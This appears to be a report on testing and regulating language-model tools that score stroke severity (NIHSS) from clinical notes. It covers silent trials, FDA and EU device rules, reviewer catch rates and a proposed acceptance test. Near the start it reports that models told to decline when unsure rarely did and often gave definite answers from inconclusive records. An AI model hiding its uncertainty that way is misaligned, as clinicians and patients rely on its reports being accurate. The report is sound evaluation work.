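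The models were prompted to decline when unsure, but they declined only 1% of questions and got about 9% wrong. Even on questions about timing, where accuracy averaged 62%, they declined just 4.9%. A hospital that sent only the declined questions to a person would miss most of the errors.

A silent trial is a safer way to test a system on current patients. The software runs on live data and stores its output, but staff do not see it, so it cannot influence the treatment or the score that a doctor records. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, which covered 1,052 admissions over six months. The program predicted length of stay and was not a language model, but the same design would suit a tool that computes scores.

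The San Diego trial included something close to a silent run, because the model also judged the control group's patients, whose doctors did not get the prompt feedback. However, the published 92% combines both groups.

### When the FDA treats software as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains when decision-support software falls outside the definition of a device. It must meet all four criteria in the law:

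1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

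The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the required inputs and explaining in plain language how the software works and how they validated it. The output should flag missing or unexpected data and let users identify its sources, for example by a guideline's date or version. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The guidance is not binding, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways.

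A tool that reads notes and reports an NIHSS total should meet the first two criteria, because it uses text, not scans. Whether it meets the third is less clear, because it gives one number instead of a list of options. In a similar example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from ordinary clinical facts, but it would regulate the same software if the prediction were for an event in the next 24 hours.

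Whether software meets the fourth criterion depends on both its design and its use. A doctor can't review the basis for a score shown only as "NIHSS 9". Showing all 15 item scores, each with the supporting sentence from the note or a warning that the note has none, would make review possible. But even that would not meet the criterion if emergency staff used the total to decide on urgent stroke treatment. The FDA's examples of devices include software that uses findings recorded at admission to indicate whether a patient should go to a major stroke centre.

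If the tool is a device, its developer has little precedent to follow. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for comments and changes no policy. One idea, quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, is to assess these devices somewhat as hospitals assess and credential clinicians. Katten, a law firm, notes that monitoring may also have to cover the general model on which a device runs.

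The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, describes how provider groups lobbied to make developers responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Developers know their software best, but they can't know how it will perform on a particular hospital's notes unless someone tests it there.

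### What the European rules require

European law has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Whether software is a device depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning what its developer claims it does, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains. The official advice, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), is not legally binding.

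Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation sets the risk class. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess whether the product meets the regulation's requirements before it goes on sale. Under the official guidance, the class also depends on how much the information matters to the decision and how ill the patient is.

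For the NIHSS tool, the likely outcomes are:

| Use of the total | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital statistics after discharge | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Routine ward care, with every item open to review | May fall outside the device definition | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Urgent decision on stroke treatment or transfer | Device | Device, probably class IIb or III |

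Different rules can therefore apply to the same code in two departments of one hospital. A tool bought for statistics would need a new legal assessment before doctors used its scores in treatment.

The EU's AI Act can add duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, if the device counts as a high-risk AI system. Under the amended timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), these rules apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to Wery's *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (2026), the amendment also aims to remove double regulation. A developer would therefore have to check which duties still apply on top of the device rules.

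### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Human review is strongly justified because models often give definite answers when the record is inconclusive, and because the examiner may know things that nobody wrote down. But review helps only if people notice mistakes. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

The most direct evidence on live use concerns treatment advice rather than scores. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where physicians later reviewed 1,469 records. The model had made harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record, so clinicians kept out only 42% of them. In 118 other encounters, risks in the clinician's first notes were fully resolved, so the tool may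 also have prevented harm.

A later randomized trial of 9,691 patients in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, suggests that the overall effect on patients was small. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model's help and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and independent reviewers found no safety problem.

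If a score tool were wrong for 8% of patients and reviewers caught 42% of its mistakes, 4.6% of patients would still have a wrong score. The true catch rate for scores could be quite different. A reviewer can quickly see that 15 marks don't add up to the total, but has to reread the note to discover that the tool missed a weak leg.

The choice of reviewer also matters. In the thrombectomy study by Zhong and colleagues, experts judged the cases where the best model and staff without formal clinical training disagreed, and the model did better in seven of eight categories. Reviewers without that training might replace some of a model's correct answers with wrong ones. Even medical professionals overlooked the impossible albumin value in MedCalc-Bench.

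Careful review also takes time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians wrote documents for simulated patients. Editing a model's draft saved an average of 59 seconds per discharge summary, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost. Referral letters took longer with the drafts. An NIHSS tool may save even less time in the emergency department, where a doctor has to examine the patient anyway. It is more useful when staff must score hundreds of old records.

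### An acceptance test for an NIHSS tool

A stroke unit that wants to use the tool for discharge scores, for example, should write down the tool's purpose and finalize the model, prompt, code and NIHSS form before testing. The sample sizes below are suggestions, not regulatory standards.

| Part of the test | What the unit does | Earlier failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Local notes | Runs the tool on 300 consecutive patients, whom two trained examiners score from the same notes without seeing its output | Llama 3 8B fell from 82.6% to 69.8% accuracy at a second hospital |
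| Step-level grading | Checks all 15 marks and the evidence for each | GPT-4o fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under stricter, step-level grading |
| Scores that cannot be computed | Deletes a necessary finding from 50 notes and compares the results with the originals | Models handled only 44% of insufficient cases correctly when asked for just an answer |
| Repeated runs | Runs every note five times | Agents got 17 to 24% of cases right on only some of three attempts |
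| Fixed rule version | Tests every scoring convention against one dated form | A script added one GCS component twice |
| Silent run | Records output on current patients for three months without showing it to staff | Models gave the right arrival time for only 20% of patients |
| Reviewer test | Gives reviewers simulated cases that include known errors | More than half of the harmful recommendations in Kenya reached the final record |
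| Updates | Repeats the tests after any change to the model, prompt, code or note template | GLM-4.7 scored lower than its predecessor with a plain prompt |

The local sample should include patients with breathing tubes, aphasia and coma, and the unit should add such cases if 300 consecutive patients include too few. If a note already states the NIHSS total, the unit should also test a copy with the total removed, so that the tool has to infer the score. Two examiners should also assess some patients independently at the bedside, to measure how often they disagree.

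A clean result still leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the unit counts any total that is at least 4 points off as a serious error and finds none in 300 patients. The true rate could still be about 1%, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so a tool with that error rate would pass by luck one time in 20.

Even if the tool gets each of the 15 marks right 99% of the time, all of them will be right for only about 86% of patients, assuming its mistakes are independent. When two mistakes cancel out, the total is correct but the display still shows the doctor wrong marks, such as weakness in a normal arm.

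As in ClinDet-Bench, the correct answer for a note with deleted findings depends on the range of possible totals. If the documented items add up to 5 and only language (0 to 3 points) is missing, the total is between 5 and 8, so the tool can report that it is below 10 but must abstain on whether it is at least 6. The original notes serve as a control to catch a tool that abstains on everything.

Repeated runs show which errors a majority vote could remove. If each run is right with probability p and the runs are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

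p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 90%, this gives 97%. But real runs often repeat the same mistake, and the San Diego system still disagreed with experts on 8% of cases after voting. The unit should therefore not treat agreement between runs as proof that an answer is correct, but it should send disagreements to a person.

The rule tests need one case for each easily missed scoring convention, such as the automatic points for a patient in a coma. Code should add up the points, and the unit should store the form's date with every score.

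The silent run can uncover problems that don't show up in tests on finished notes. At the time of discharge, the final examination may not be in the record yet, or a doctor may have copied it from the day before. The unit should save the time of each output and the documents the tool used, then compare the tool's total with one scored from a fresh bedside examination. It should also measure how long staff would need to check each score.

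Overall accuracy can rise after an update that introduces new errors, so it is not enough on its own to judge the update. If a new version corrects 12 of the 300 totals but makes errors in 9 that were previously correct, accuracy rises by one percentage point. Clinicians should review those nine cases before the unit accepts the update, especially if the patients all have the same condition.

Between updates, the unit should have someone score a random sample of patients each month without seeing the tool's output. In a sample of 30, an error that affects 2% of patients has a 55% chance of not appearing (0.98³⁰). Over six monthly samples, that chance falls to about 3%, so the unit should pool its monthly results. It should also keep the tool's previous version ready in case it has to switch back.
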